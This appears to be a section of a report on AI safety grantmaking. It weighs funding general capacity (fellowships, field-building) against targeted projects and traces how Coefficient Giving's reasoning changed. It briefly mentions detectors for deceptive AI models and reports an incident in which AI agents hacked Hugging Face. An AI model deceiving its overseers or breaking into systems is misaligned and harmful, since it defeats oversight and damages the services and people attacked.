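A funder who has settled on capacity still has to choose a programme. Suppose one fellowship trains engineers and is worth 8 under the narrow model and 2 under the broad one, while another trains political scientists and is worth 2 and 8. At a credence of 0.6 in the narrow model, the engineers' fellowship has an expected value of 5.6 and the political scientists' 4.4. At a credence of 0.4, the figures are reversed. If she chose capacity to avoid relying on her credences, she still has to rely on them to choose between the fellowships. She risks less than she would with targeted projects, however, because the wrong fellowship is still worth 2 and the wrong project is worth nothing.

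*Meta-EA Needs Models* makes a related complaint about recruitment to effective altruism. The usual reasons for recruiting all seem good, but they imply efforts of very different orders of magnitude. One is that the world would probably be better if every machine-learning engineer were mildly concerned about AI. A funder with that goal would want a cheap course for an enormous number of people. If she wanted ten new research leaders, she would spend far more on each of a few dozen people. Both approaches build capacity, so "capacity is useful under every risk model" doesn't help her choose between them.

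A funder who supports capacity by default will find it harder to learn from her mistakes. If a detector for deceptive models doesn't work, someone can show that it doesn't. A weak fellowship can go on for years while its fellows are happy and its graduates get good jobs. Suppose a funder gives $5 million a year to a useless programme and has a 20% chance each year of finding out. She will spend $25 million on average before she stops. If the chance were 70%, which may be more realistic for a technical project, she would spend about $7 million. Supporters of capacity funding can fairly reply that projects also fail invisibly, because a published paper may have no effect on anyone's decisions. A funder should therefore decide in advance what would count as failure in either case. This will probably take more work for capacity, such as paying for an admissions lottery so that fellows can be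 compared with applicants who weren't admitted.

### How one large funder's reasoning changed

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been making these choices since 2015. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser explained why its staff found it hard to fund specific policies. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or give an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics more cooperative, or leave less time to prepare. He called this "sign uncertainty" because the funder doesn't know whether reaching her goal would be good or bad.

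His example shows how a grant can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. A $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so it produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 per unit. If it instead had a 60% chance of doing 50 units of harm, the average would fall to 10 units, at $100,000 per unit, and a funder with many other options would probably turn the grant down.

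The foundation therefore paid for research into which goals would help, and for field-building such as scholarships and career advice. It also funded advice to governments and a few goals its staff had come to believe in, including better ways to ensure that advanced AI systems work as intended. Muehlhauser said there was no concrete list of such goals because the staff's expectations were still changing.

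Muehlhauser's own historical example gives less support to general capacity than his conclusion might suggest. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and his coauthors wrote a report on what might happen to the Soviet arsenal and presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the story only to show that governance can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk from technology. The work the foundations funded looks more like a targeted project than general capacity, and the problem was already obvious. But the work depended on people who already knew enough to write the report, so earlier spending on expertise deserves some of the credit.

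Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few interventions were obvious when the foundation started. It gave grantees a lot of freedom and funded people who disagreed about what the risks were, which they consider a strength. For example, groups it had funded produced both a paper suggesting that language models could help untrained people develop pathogens and a RAND paper that found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. By the time they wrote, capacity was only one of the foundation's three headings.

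In its latest announcement, Coefficient Giving doesn't say that capacity comes before specific goals. It now reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and expects to reject many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. One team plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across different arrival dates.

Its staff have also become more specific about what they want people to do. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* made "more proactive and ambitious grantmaking" a goal for 2026. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff now identify a critical gap before recruiting a founder to fill it. Examples include the need for a credible scorecard for AI companies and for technology to check whether parties keep to an agreement. Staff had to close an open call for proposals to make time for this.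 Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) similarly asks founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns."

The foundation's grants have changed along with its reasons for funding capacity, so this history is weaker evidence of suspicious convergence than it could appear. In 2020 the foundation funded capacity because it didn't know which goals to pursue. It supported flexible researchers and waited to see what they found. In 2026 it funds capacity because it has too few people to pursue its goals, and it often chooses the problem before the person. Much of its newer capacity funding has therefore moved closer to what this report calls targeted projects.

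One older investment has already proved useful for an investigation that nobody could have commissioned in 2021. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that OpenAI turned to Redwood Research, which the foundation had helped to start, after AI agents hacked Hugging Face. This is good evidence that a standing team can answer new questions under the narrow model. But because the incident was close to Redwood's speciality, it is little evidence of whether the team could have moved to the broad model.

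### Five questions for a funder

The premises of the argument for funding capacity are easier to check when written as questions. A funder can answer them on one page before reading any applications.

1. **How divided are my credences?** She should write down a number. The more she favours one model, the more capacity has to achieve to beat a project aimed at it, and at 90% she probably needs a project.
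2. **What does the field already fund?** Last year's grants will tell her more than anyone's strategy document. She should look for training that nobody will pay to put to use, as well as for problems that have money but no people.
3. **What would make me redirect this capacity?** A good answer names an event, a date and the person who would decide. For example, she might move ten fellows to the study of corporate decision-making if a survey finds that AI systems make a third of major decisions by the end of 2028. If she can't think of anything that would change her plans, flexibility is worth nothing to her.
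4. **When would it be ready?** The answer should be the date of the first result that someone could use, which may be a year or more after the first class graduates.
5. **What is the best targeted project I am passing over?** She should be able to name the applicant and the budget. If she has searched properly and found nothing, that is a real reason to fund capacity. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, recalled that when his team looked for technical safety grants it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready to fund.

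She should also ask how the grant could do harm, particularly if graduates are likely to join the teams that make AI more capable.

### A small donor, a foundation and a government agency

A donor with $20,000 and a credence of 0.6 in the narrow model could fund two-fifths of a fellowship at $50,000 a place. If one fellow in five wouldn't otherwise have entered the field, her donation adds 0.08 of a researcher. She will have no say in what that researcher works on, so she benefits from the flexibility only if she trusts the programme and its larger funders to use it well.

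The donor's advantage is what she happens to know. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2024), pointed out in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had limited staff and knowledge, and that many important activities were impossible for it or didn't suit its strengths. If the donor knows a political scientist who needs $20,000 to find out how much a government still depends on its citizens' taxes, she may have found a project that no foundation will see. If she doesn't know anyone like that, giving to a well-chosen fund is a better default than giving to capacity, though she could favor capacity when her options seem otherwise equal.

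A foundation that gives away $500 million a year has the resources to compare capacity grants with other grants. Its grants make up a large part of the field's funding, so it can create a surplus or shortage that other donors have to respond to. It can redirect capacity when grants come up for renewal, and it can pay for people now and their projects later. Reserving a share of its budget for capacity suits it well, provided it reviews that share whenever its credences or expected dates change.

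When staff time is scarce, it can be sensible to fund whole organizations rather than individual projects. If a grantmaker has time to investigate 20 grants a year, she can give away $10 million in project grants of $500,000 each, or $200 million in grants of $10 million to whole organizations. If unspent money does no good, the projects must do more than 20 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. But money she doesn't spend this year can still do good next year, and a foundation that forgets this may fund large organizations mainly because they are easier to fund.

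A government research agency has the best reason to make capacity its default, at least for some kinds of capacity. It spends the money of citizens who disagree about the risks and never chose its risk model, so the argument from fairness applies to it more strongly than to a private funder. It may also be able to build things that donors can't buy, such as secure laboratories, official statistics on how firms use AI, and inspection teams with a legal right to examine unreleased models. These would be useful whether the danger came from one deceptive system or from a slow loss of human influence.

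Time is the agency's main difficulty. If a new programme needs a year for budget approval, six months for recruitment and four years for doctoral training, one requested in October 2026 will produce its first graduates in April 2032. An agency that expects critical decisions before then should borrow scientists from universities and other departments, and commission specific projects from people who can already do them.

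A funder may also lose control of the capacity it builds. A new minister could tell a team of AI specialists to stop inspecting systems and start helping departments buy them, which under the gradual disempowerment model might be worse than having no team. A legislature could make this harder by writing the team's duty to inspect into law and giving it a budget that lasts longer than one government. The team would then be less flexible, but the public could be more confident about its purpose.
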